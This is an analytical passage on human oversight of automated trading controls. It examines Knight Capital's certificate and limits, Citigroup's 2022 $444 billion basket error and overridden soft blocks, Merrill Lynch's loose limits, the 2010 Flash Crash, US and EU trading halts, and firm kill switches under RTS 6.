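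With the correct wording, the certificate would have been false rather than incomplete, and it would not have prevented the losses. The chief executive had the power to order a new control and months to do so, but neither he nor the eight people who reported to him knew that one was missing. On this evidence, the certificate made him answerable for the controls without improving them. In the terms used earlier, it formalized his authority over them. The same duty might have been more useful to a chief executive whose staff had tested for malfunctions.

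### What the remedy left for people to decide

Knight's staff had decided before August 2012 that the 33 Account should hold no more than $2 million, but that limit had no effect on the router.

An automatic block shifts authority from the people watching the screen to the people who set the limit days or weeks before trading, who now determine what the system can do. Staff no longer decide whether to stop at $2 million as positions pile up, though they could not have made that decision in time anyway.

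The SEC's case against Knight shows how far the regulator had moved from relying on people to watch trading. The SEC noted that PMON depended entirely on human monitoring and could not prevent an order. WilmerHale's summary of the violations included Knight's reliance on people, rather than automatic alerts, to monitor its exposure. The SEC thus treated human monitoring without an automatic stop as a failure of control under a rule meant to keep firms in control of their trading.

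People could still have helped where they had enough time. A second technician could have compared the eight servers in the days before 1 August, and the SEC concluded that a written procedure for this check could have prevented the incident. Staff also had almost an hour and a half to act on the e-mails before the market opened. Someone who had read one and understood what Power Peg was could have kept the router switched off.

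The people who set limits need time and information of their own. To choose a limit for the 33 Account, they would have to know how large its positions become on a busy but normal day and how much the firm could afford to lose. They also need to know how the limit performs. ESMA expects firms to record at least how often each control is triggered and to use these statistics when they revise it. A count of zero, like a trader's record of no refusals, does not show whether a control works, but the tests that firms must also run can help.

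Connecting a limit to an automatic block also changes the incentives of the person who sets it. When a low limit stops orders instead of only appearing in a document, every false alarm can lose the firm a trade or annoy a customer, so traders have a reason to ask for a higher limit.

### Whether a firm's own limit is a form of public control

One objection to this whole approach is that the trading firm chooses the limit, even though the public has an interest in orderly markets. A firm will want to protect its own capital, but it has less reason to care about a sudden price change that harms other investors. When a broker trades with its own money, the rule relies on the broker to set its own limits, although the SEC would not let customers police themselves.

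Merrill Lynch, a large US broker, had automatic limits on orders but set them too high to be of use. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days' trading. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, after the Knight failure had made the danger of weak controls clear. In April and May 2013, erroneous orders that passed Merrill's controls caused two companies' shares to fall by 99% and then recover within seconds.

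Weak pre-trade controls remain a problem. FINRA, which oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision, still devotes a section of its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) to the market access rule. According to FindKnowDo's summary, *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, the report's findings include firms that set unreasonable credit and capital thresholds. In the EU, a review that ESMA and national authorities began in 2024 found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust.

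The main argument for letting firms set their own limits is that a regulator would find it hard to choose better ones. A suitable limit depends on a firm's capital, its customers and the shares it trades, and it may need to change within a day. A single limit for every broker would be too high to protect a small one or too low for a large one to do business. The firm knows its own circumstances and has money at risk. Knight's loss gave other brokers a much stronger financial reason to check their limits than its $12 million penalty did.

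Firms choose their own limits under the rule, but the limits must be reasonable, and the SEC can punish a firm for choosing a bad one. Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million, then the highest SEC penalty under the rule. After the investigation began, it cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. By September 2016 the SEC had also penalised at least five other firms, including Knight, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The SEC therefore has real authority over the limits, but in these cases it acted late. Merrill's penalty came more than two years after the last of the disruptions. Regulators could act sooner by inspecting limits before an accident, if they had the staff and data to judge them.

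Exchanges can add limits that the trading firm doesn't choose. Some firms had asked the SEC to make exchanges responsible for certain pre-trade checks, so that every order on a market would face the same checks. The SEC kept brokers primarily responsible but let exchanges add their own controls. European law makes such controls mandatory. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, the UK version of an EU rule, requires each trading venue to run its own price collars and limits on the value and volume of an order.

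A venue's price collar could have stopped some of Merrill's orders, since they moved prices so far. Its limits on order size would have stopped few of Knight's, which were small. An exchange also could not have compared the child orders with the customers' original instructions, because only Knight had those. The public depends on the firm to set a sensible limit for that kind of error, and on the regulator to check that limit before the error happens.

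## Warnings a trader can override: Citigroup in 2022 and the rule on hard blocks

Knight Capital needed a hard block, a limit that no trader can override. Many trading systems also use a weaker check called a soft block, which shows a warning but lets the trader continue, leaving the decision to the person who may have just made the mistake. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker overrode 646 soft-block warnings with one click. The trader had meant to sell $58 million of European shares but sent orders worth $196 billion to the firm's trading algorithm.

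### How $58 million became $444 billion

Both of the firm's UK regulators investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the morning almost minute by minute.

Citigroup had received a request to sell futures on the MSCI World index, which tracks shares in many countries. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so a trader on the Delta One desk set out to sell shares to offset part of that risk. The desk sells clients products that follow the price of shares or indices. A spreadsheet tool for working out which shares to sell was unavailable, so at 8:54 a.m. the trader entered the European part of the trade directly into the desk's order system, PTE.

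PTE accepted the size of a basket, a group of shares traded together, as either an amount of money or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the 349 orders PTE created had a total value of about $444 billion.

A missing price then hid the mistake. To check the size, the trader looked at a field that normally showed the basket's value at a reference price. PTE could not get that price from its data feed and used −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000, close enough to the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

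### 711 alerts and a final confirmation

When the trader clicked "Execute", PTE opened a single pop-up containing 711 alerts, 65 of them for hard blocks and the rest for soft blocks. It showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling through the alerts.

The desk had a soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million, and this basket triggered it. But the warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price data, showed only that PTE could not find the total. Many other lines were warnings about single orders above $50 million, which would have been a strong clue to the error in a basket meant to total $58 million.

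The trader chose to override the warnings. PTE cancelled the orders that had hit hard blocks and opened a second pop-up, "Final Trade Confirmation", for the other 291. The trader clicked "OK" on this pop-up, which showed the orders' total value as about $196 billion, which was roughly 3,400 times what the trader intended.

Both regulators criticised the first pop-up because traders could dismiss it so easily. Its length cannot explain why the trader also clicked through the final confirmation, which was short and contained the right number. The trader may have done so out of habit. In November 2020, a basket on a Citigroup Delta One desk had run into another problem after the trader closed a pop-up warning about price limits. According to the PRA, that trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Frequent false alarms can teach people to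 ignore real warnings, which is the opposite of automation bias.

### What the automatic controls stopped

The regulators give two sets of figures for what Citigroup's controls blocked. The FCA (2024) said in its press release that the controls stopped $255 billion and let $189 billion through. Elsewhere the figures are $248 billion and $196 billion. The difference comes from seven orders that passed PTE but that CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system, refused.

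| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created a basket in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| PTE's hard blocks stopped some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| PTE sent the rest to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart refused some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| CitiSmart began to trade the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart later suspended most of these | 242 | $163 billion |
| CitiSmart never suspended the others | 42 | $24.6 billion |

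CitiSmart rejected the seven orders because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday, not because the orders were too large. The $248 billion figure is therefore the better measure of what the hard blocks achieved.

The blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value, but only a sixth of the orders. PTE blocked an order only if it was worth more than $2 billion or covered more than 200 million shares. The average order in the basket the trader meant to create would have been worth about $166,000, so the value limit was some 12,000 times higher. The orders that got through averaged about $670 million each.

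The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA found that the same control in London would have cancelled every order. A hard block on orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume would have done the same. PTE had such a block, but it covered only orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. Citigroup added both controls to the London desk's algorithmic orders within 11 days of the incident.

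The algorithm's slow pace also limited the damage. The trader had chosen a strategy that sells a large order in small pieces through the day, so less than 1% of the $189 billion had traded when the trader cancelled the order. Even so, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges across Europe and lost $48 million. Several European indices dropped sharply for a few minutes. One that covers Europe excluding the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

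One of CitiSmart's own controls could have suspended more orders. It paused trading in a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. The control worked as designed during the incident two years later, but the threshold was still 15%. No one reviewed it again until after the incident, when Citigroup returned it to 5%.

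### The people watching the alerts

Citigroup also had staff who monitored trading as it happened. One team, the Algorithmic Service Desk, watched the orders that the firm's own traders sent to CitiSmart. Its staff were on leave that morning, and at 8:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, it handed its duties to a desk that normally watched orders from outside clients. The monitoring team was already short-staffed because one post had been vacant for a year.

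Between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46, CitiSmart generated 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The covering desk did not raise any of them with the trader or anyone else. Its staff were busy with clients asking why the market was falling, and they called other trading desks and checked the news to find out. The answer was in their own monitoring system, which, as the PRA pointed out, showed that all 284 alerts came from a single desk and trader.

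A separate team looked for signs of disorderly markets, using a system that selected alerts from several sources. The system passed on only eight of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and those eight accounted for a small part of the total value. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

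The covering desk received too many separate alerts, while the other team received too few. Combining the 284 lines into one alert would have helped more than hiring more people to read them. An alert that one trader had just submitted $189 billion of orders would have been much harder to miss.

Citigroup had known about a similar weakness since May 2018. In that case, a client wanted to move a large holding, which required matching buy and sell orders for the same shares. An exchange rejected both orders because they were too big. The monitoring system did not rank alerts by size or link related orders, and staff worked through the alerts in sequence. They resubmitted part of the buy order and did not see the rejected sell order until the market had closed. The firm lost $2.7 million, and its internal review recommended ranking alerts by value and risk.

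### Four years of warnings

The PRA's investigation covered April 2018 to May 2022. During that period, Citigroup's own auditors, its compliance staff and its regulator repeatedly found faults in its trading controls.

In August 2020, internal auditors found that managers of the share-trading business in Europe did not monitor whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks in PTE, the system the Delta One desk also used. The auditors warned that mistaken orders might get through and disrupt the market, which is close to what happened in 2022. They rated only 66% of the controls they tested as effective. Two months later, the compliance team also reported that managers were not monitoring overrides.

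Traders could weaken some limits themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum value allowed in a system that quotes prices to clients. Firm policy required a risk committee to approve each change, but the traders did not know this. Although only 31 of the changes raised the limit, traders could make them without approval, so the limit was closer to a soft block than a hard one.

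The PRA wrote to firms in August 2020 about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. It told Citigroup in 2019, 2020 and 2021 that its controls fell short, and listed preventive controls among 11 concerns in January 2022, three months before the incident. Citigroup fixed a large majority of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff had reported, and kept the regulator informed of its progress. But its planned improvements did not add the New York basket limit to the London system in time.

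In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The two fines together exceeded the trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty had been a small fraction of its loss. The PRA's case was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA on the case. Both regulators accepted that the trader had made the initial mistake but penalised the firm for failing to stop it.

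### ESMA's standard for hard and soft blocks

The falling prices affected exchanges in the EU, although the firm was in London and outside ESMA's reach. ESMA and national supervisors first sent questionnaires to a sample of EU firms. In January 2024, ESMA (2024) announced a fuller joint review of how firms set and monitored their pre-trade controls and used hard and soft blocks. It reported uneven results in July 2025 and promised guidance, according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025).

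Finland's part of the review gives more detail on a few firms. Manninen, Pesonen and Åkerfeldt (2024), in *Teema-arvio algoritmista kaupankäyntiä harjoittavien sijoituspalvelun tarjoajien toteuttamasta kauppaa edeltävästä valvonnasta*, found that compliance staff at some of them appeared to have no role in pre-trade controls. At one firm, even risk managers took no part. All the firms said that a trader needed a second person from the firm to bypass a hard block. Those with soft blocks had at least two people handle each alert. These were the firms' own written answers, and the Finnish supervisor found it hard to judge from them whether the limits were suitable.

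ESMA's February 2026 briefing sets a stricter standard for hard blocks. A block does not count as hard if a trader or the trading desk can override it. Traders also may not get around it by changing its settings or splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. The firm must thoroughly review the limit before letting a blocked order through, and risk management and compliance staff must take part in any change to the limit. A Finnish firm that relied only on a second person's approval would therefore fall short of this standard.

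ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but does not require them. A soft block should have a lower threshold than the hard limit, so that the trader gets a warning before an order reaches that limit. Monitoring staff should see the warning too, and several warnings in quick succession should prompt them to look for unusual trading. ESMA also recommends that traders have to take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details.

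That last recommendation would improve on a button that dismisses 646 warnings, but its effect depends on what the trader has to enter. If asked to repeat the quantity, the Citigroup trader might well have typed 58 million again, having had that number in mind. If PTE had instead asked for the basket's total value in dollars, the trader would probably have typed 58 million, and the software could have compared that with $196 billion and blocked the order.

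Meeting ESMA's definition of a hard block would not have been enough to prevent the incident either. No trader could override Citigroup's $2 billion limit, so it was a hard block, but it was far too high and applied to one order at a time. The five controls that RTS 6 lists do not include a limit on the value of a whole basket. ESMA's checks on parent and child orders would not have limited the basket's total value, because in CitiSmart each share in the basket had its own parent order. RTS 6 does require firms to block orders that would endanger their risk limits. A supervisor could use that duty to demand a basket limit, though the firm would still set the amount.

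The briefing is not binding, and national supervisors do not have to follow it or give reasons for not doing so. Its influence depends on whether they use it in inspections, as ESMA encourages them to. But the duties it interprets are binding, so a firm that lets traders override every limit could still breach RTS 6.

### An empty confirmation and a human rescue

The incident can support opposite conclusions about human oversight. The trader approved the basket at three successive screens, which suggests the confirmations were a formality. But the trader also found the mistake and cancelled the orders before either monitoring team raised the alarm.

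By the tests of authority set out earlier, the trader had real power over the basket but did not use it. "Cancel all" would have stopped the basket, and no order could reach the market before the final click, so there was time to check. The information was poor at first, but the last screen showed a figure that should have alarmed anyone who read it.

Traders may have cancelled other mistaken baskets after seeing the pop-ups, so one failure does not prove that the warnings never changed an outcome. It would help to know how often traders overrode them and how many of those orders were wrong, but the 2020 audit had found that managers did not monitor overrides. The firm could also have planted faulty baskets to see whether anyone stopped them, as with the trader who never refuses an order.

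At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The trader expected to see a long position of $1.075 billion, which would gain if shares rose. Instead the screen showed a short position of $800 million, growing quickly and concentrated in Europe. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. If selling had continued at its average pace of about $100 million a minute, it would have reached roughly $3.5 billion by the time the monitoring team sent its e-mail.

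The trader's cancellation helped, but it came late and depended partly on luck. The European index had already fallen by 4% when the trader opened the risk screen, so the cancellation limited further selling but did not prevent the disruption. The trader had opened the screen for another reason. There were still orders to cancel only because the hard blocks had removed the largest ones and the algorithm was selling the rest slowly.

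The trader's state of mind may explain why they missed $196 billion at 8:56 but noticed $800 million at 9:07. At the pop-ups, the trader had already checked the size and was trying to get the order out. On the risk screen, the trader was looking for a particular number and found a different one. If this explanation is right, people are better at catching errors when they compare a result with what they expected than when they confirm an instruction they have just given.

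Automatic blocks are better suited to absurd errors than warnings a trader can override. Rejecting a $444 billion basket takes no judgement, and letting a person decide adds only the risk of a careless click. But making every warning a hard block would stop legitimate business. The desk had an exposure of more than $1 billion to manage that morning, so it could have had good reason to sell a basket above its $100 million soft limit.

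Catching smaller mistakes still depends on the trader. Citigroup has since added a $4 billion limit, but a trader who typed one zero too many and created a $580 million basket would see only a soft warning about its total. Whether that warning works matters more than whether it could have stopped the $444 billion basket, because a tenfold error is easier to overlook.

After noticing the mistake, the trader needed several attempts to cancel the orders. About three and a half minutes passed between opening the risk screen and cancelling them. At the average pace, Citigroup sold another $350 million of shares in that time.

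## The power to stop: kill switches, trading halts and the Flash Crash

The Citigroup trader cancelled one basket of orders. A firm can also withdraw all its orders at once, an exchange can suspend trading in a share, and a market-wide rule can halt trading on every US stock exchange. For each of these powers, a person or a machine must decide when to stop and when to restart. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which led to the current US rules on trading halts, software stopped a futures market for five seconds and restarted it without any human decision.

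### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt that day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had fallen about 2.5%, and buyers were becoming scarce. Many investors use the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, to bet on the whole market or protect themselves against a fall. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the joint report on the crash by SEC and CFTC staff, who found that waiting buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

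At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. It could have asked a broker to find buyers for the whole block or entered the orders by hand, but it chose an algorithm set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the order was filled. The algorithm sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. The same company had needed more than five hours to sell that many before, when it combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time.

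High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell quickly and hold little for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. At 2:41 they began to sell them, and soon they were passing the same contracts back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, and the algorithm's target for the next minute is therefore 900. If fast traders resell the same contracts to each other until the volume reaches 40,000, the target rises to 3,600, even though no new buyer has arrived.

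Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by 1.7% in those 15 seconds. Waiting buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused the E-mini at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). It is meant to prevent falling prices from setting off investors' automatic sell orders, which would push prices down further. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011). Trading resumed five seconds later, and the price steadied and then rose. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, measured a fall of 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause and a rise of 6.4% in the next 23 minutes. The mutual fund's algorithm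 kept selling as prices rose, until about 2:51.

Individual shares had a second crisis just as the futures recovered. Many of the firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move, so that staff could work out whether the prices were real, how much risk the firm was carrying and whether exchanges would later cancel trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms then offered worse prices or left the market. Some went back to trading by hand, but could follow only part of their usual range of shares because volume had risen almost tenfold.

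With few serious offers left, some trades took place at "stub quotes", extreme prices that firms posted only to satisfy a duty to quote continuously. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. By about 3:00 p.m. staff had checked their data and systems, buyers had returned, and most prices were back to normal.

By pausing their own systems, these firms returned the decision to trade to their staff and gave them some time to make it. But each pause removed a possible buyer while other investors' sell orders kept arriving. CME's pause stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, so nobody could keep selling while potential buyers were deciding what to do.

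### What researchers dispute

Waddell & Reed, the fund company widely blamed for the sale, said it had not intentionally disrupted the market. The official figures don't settle how much of the blame it deserves. By 2:45 p.m. its algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the more than 80,000 net sold by all sellers who were adjusting longer-term investments. But comparable buyers had bought only about 50,000, so without the algorithm's sales, buying and selling would have been roughly in balance if everyone else had behaved the same way.

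Regulators had been less certain earlier in the investigation. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that they thought the fall in the futures might have resulted from the turmoil rather than triggered it.

Kirilenko and his co-authors concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by buying or selling the last contracts available at a price just before slower traders could. Their work does not independently confirm the official account, because the joint report relied partly on an early version of their paper to describe the trigger. The CFTC later closed academic access to the data, so they could not directly estimate the cost that fast traders imposed on others.

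*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises several other researchers' explanations. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that order flow had become increasingly "toxic" before the crash, meaning that dealers were more likely to be trading with people who knew more than they did. Cespa and Foucault described a loop in which prices become less informative as trading dries up, which makes traders even less willing to trade. Biais, Foucault and Moinas saw the danger in fast traders who could process news before slower ones. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. The CFTC had alleged that his orders contributed to the conditions behind the crash.

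These explanations differ on what started the fall, but in most of them dealers or buyers withdraw as prices become harder to trust. A pause could interrupt that withdrawal whatever caused it. The recovery after CME's five-second pause fits this idea, but one recovery can't prove it, since prices might have turned then anyway. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more short pauses, each followed by an auction that makes traders submit their orders together instead of racing each other.

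In the five-second pause, a trader could notice that trading had stopped and perhaps cancel an order, but could hardly find out why prices were falling. Much of the new buying interest probably came from algorithms, or from people who had already decided what they would pay. The pause may have protected investors without giving any of them a chance to make a meaningful decision.

### Cancelling trades after the close

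That evening, people at the exchanges and FINRA met and agreed to cancel trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. level. The decision covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, and many of the trades came from small investors' orders.

These officials had the records and the time that traders had lacked at 2:45. However, their cut-off was hard to predict and treated similar losses very differently. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who sold it for $17 did not, because a price 62.5% too low met the cut-off and one 57.5% too low did not. Traders complained that the process was not transparent.

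The possibility that trades would be cancelled had also affected the crash. Suppose a firm had bought shares at half price and sold futures to protect itself against a further fall. If the exchange cancelled the share purchase, the firm would be left with only its futures position, and would lose money as the market recovered. Firms told investigators that they had worried about being left with one side of a trade. A power to correct mistakes later can therefore discourage people from buying when buyers are most needed.

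In September 2010 the SEC approved more objective standards for cancelling erroneous trades. Officials would still make the cancellations, but they would have less freedom to choose the cutoff after the event.

### Who stops the market and who restarts it

The existing market-wide circuit breakers did not halt trading on 6 May. They required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell about 9%, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by US exchanges, FINRA and industry advisers. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that trigger did not operate after 2:30 p.m. and the large sale began at 2:32 p.m.

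In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the replacement the agency approved in May 2012, known as limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a moving band around a share's recent average price. The usual band is 5% either side for shares in large companies and 10% for most others. If a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes, they can trade only between $95 and $105, so a sale at one cent is impossible. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes on all US exchanges.

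The SEC also approved new market-wide triggers in 2012, based on the S&P 500. Every second, a computer compares the index with the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes. Neither halt can happen more than once a day or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any hour ends trading for the day.

Rules fix what triggers a trading pause and how long it lasts. Trading in the share then usually resumes with an auction on the exchange where the company is listed. The orders that investors choose to submit during the pause determine the new price, because the exchange looks for a single price at which it can match as many of them as possible.

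EU law leaves more of the design to each trading venue. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) on notifying temporary halts explains that, under Article 48 of MiFID II, a regulated market must be able to halt or constrain trading after a significant price movement. The venue chooses its own thresholds and restart procedure. If it is a major market for the investment, it must notify its national authority of the halt, so that authorities can consider whether trading elsewhere should stop too. Officials therefore decide whether a halt should spread, whereas the US rules settle this in advance.

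The EU is moving towards more detailed rules. In April 2025 ESMA published draft standards on circuit breakers (Mondo Visione, *ESMA Delivers Rules On The Single Volume Cap*, 2025). The standards would require venues to have trading halts, price collars or similar mechanisms, would set principles for choosing the thresholds, and would make venues disclose information about them, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*. The disclosure would help traders know in advance when a venue might halt trading.

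| Stopping power | What triggers it | How long it lasts | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME's Stop Logic in 2010 | Software detects a threatened chain of sell orders | Five seconds on 6 May | Automatically |
| US price bands | A share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | At least five minutes | Auction on the listing exchange |
| US market-wide breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | Share-by-share auctions, or a normal opening the next day |
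| EU venue halt | A price moves beyond the venue's own threshold | The venue decides | Under the venue's procedures |
| A firm's kill switch | The firm decides to withdraw its orders | Until the firm is ready | The firm decides |

### 1,278 halts on one day

On 24 August 2015, worries about China's economy caused heavy selling as US markets opened. The price bands set off 1,278 trading halts, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Many affected exchange-traded funds, whose shares represent a basket of other investments.

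A trader needs to know what such a fund's holdings are worth to judge whether the fund is cheap. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of nearly half of the shares the funds held that morning. Without those prices, buyers held back and the funds' own prices plunged, which triggered halts. The delays can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that followed Nasdaq companies was also extremely volatile.

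A five-minute pause gave traders time, but they still lacked the share prices they needed because another safeguard had removed them. Halts in individual funds could also repeat if an auction restarted trading at a price that few investors trusted.

The NYSE concluded in *Strengthening U.S. equity* that the episode had shown a need to handle such price dislocations better. One answer is to keep a share or fund closed for longer if its auction doesn't produce a price within a reasonable range, and to widen that range in steps. By March 2020, only some exchanges did this automatically. The MWCB Working Group found that after that month's market-wide halts, funds covered by such extensions were less likely than others to be halted again within 30 minutes. The two groups contained different funds, so the extensions may not explain all of the difference.

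### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

The 2012 market-wide triggers first fired during the pandemic, when the 7% trigger halted trading on four days in less than two weeks.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began (New York time) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
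| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 shares had completed their opening auctions. No person could have made that decision so quickly, but people had prepared for it. As a halt became likely on each of the four days, NYSE staff opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators. The call continued until every share was trading again.

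CME did not receive the automatic halt message, so its staff stopped trading by hand when they heard about the halt on the call. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 futures and options contracts traded. CME let those trades stand, but other exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades that reached the public record after the halts had begun.

A minute's delay did little visible harm in March 2020, but a similar delay could have mattered in the Flash Crash, when the E-mini lost 1.7% in 15 seconds. The CME employees had the right information and the power to act, but it is less clear what they added to the decision, since the rule had already determined that trading should stop.

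Investors had a more substantial choice. Fifteen minutes is enough for a fund manager to read the news, call a colleague and decide whether to withdraw an order or buy at a lower price. Exchanges accepted new orders and cancellations during the halts, but differences in their procedures caused some confusion at first. Every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

CME later changed its rules to give investors better information before shares reopen. Since October 2020, S&P 500 futures have resumed trading ten minutes into a 15-minute halt. During the last five minutes, investors can see what others will pay for the market as a whole while deciding what to offer for individual shares.

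### Whether halts calm or hasten selling

A committee led by Nicholas Brady, later the US Treasury Secretary, recommended circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. It hoped a "time-out" would curb panic and attract buyers by showing them how many people wanted to sell. Critics fear a "magnet effect", in which traders hurry to sell before a halt locks them in, making the halt more likely.

China's experience appeared to confirm this fear. China introduced market-wide breakers in 2016 and suspended them after four days because many blamed them for panic selling, according to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*. In the United States, breakers stopped trading for 30 minutes on 27 October 1997 after the Dow had fallen by only 4.5%. When trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which set off a second halt that closed the market for the day.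 Many in the industry suspected that the low, closely spaced triggers had added to the selling.

The 2020 evidence is more favourable to halts. The MWCB Working Group found that prices became less volatile after trading resumed, and saw no sign that the triggers had attracted selling. The S&P 500 fell 6.1% on 11 March without reaching the first trigger at 7%, and 12.2% on 16 March without reaching the second at 13%. These near misses are evidence against a strong magnet effect, but they are only two observations. The group's members and advisers also included large trading firms and the exchanges that run the halts.

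A study by WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders held back from aggressive trading just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more mixed results using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading reopened, but trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

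The possibility of a halt can also affect prices on days when trading isn't stopped. Chen and co-authors modelled a market with and without a circuit breaker and found that having one generally lowers prices, MIT Sloan reports. A 15-minute halt may allow time to fix a faulty algorithm, but it can't end a pandemic. Chen also asked whether the market needed to be stopped so often in 2020, when investors were reacting to a real economic shock.

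The details of a halt probably matter more than whether a market has one. A trader who expects a 15-minute interruption has less reason to rush to trade beforehand than one who expects to be shut out until the next day. The 2020 results are therefore weak evidence about the 20% trigger, which has never been reached, and the MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about it.

People have kept control mainly by changing the thresholds in the periods between crises. The first US triggers, in 1988, were equivalent to falls of 12% and 19%. The exchanges replaced them with much lower ones in 1997, raised them to 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998, and set the present levels in 2012. People now exercise this authority in committee rather than during the trading day. That gives them time and data, although the breakers had fired on only five days in three decades.

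### The firm's kill switch

Price moves trigger an exchange's trading halt, so the halt may not stop a faulty algorithm whose orders have not yet moved prices far. The firm that runs the algorithm can act sooner. Under Article 12 of RTS 6, an EU trading firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, so staff can stop one faulty algorithm without withdrawing the whole firm from the market.

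Article 16 requires the trader in charge of an algorithm to monitor it for problems in real time, along with someone from risk management or another independent control team. This second monitor must not work under the trader and must be able to challenge them. Automatic alerts must appear within five seconds of a problem, including when one of the firm's algorithms triggers a venue's circuit breaker. Venues and regulators must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times.

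These duties provide a second pair of eyes and a way to act, but they don't guarantee that anyone will notice the right alert, as Citigroup's monitoring teams showed. A firm building up unwanted positions at Knight's average rate would also add about $12.5 million to them in the five seconds before the alert was due.

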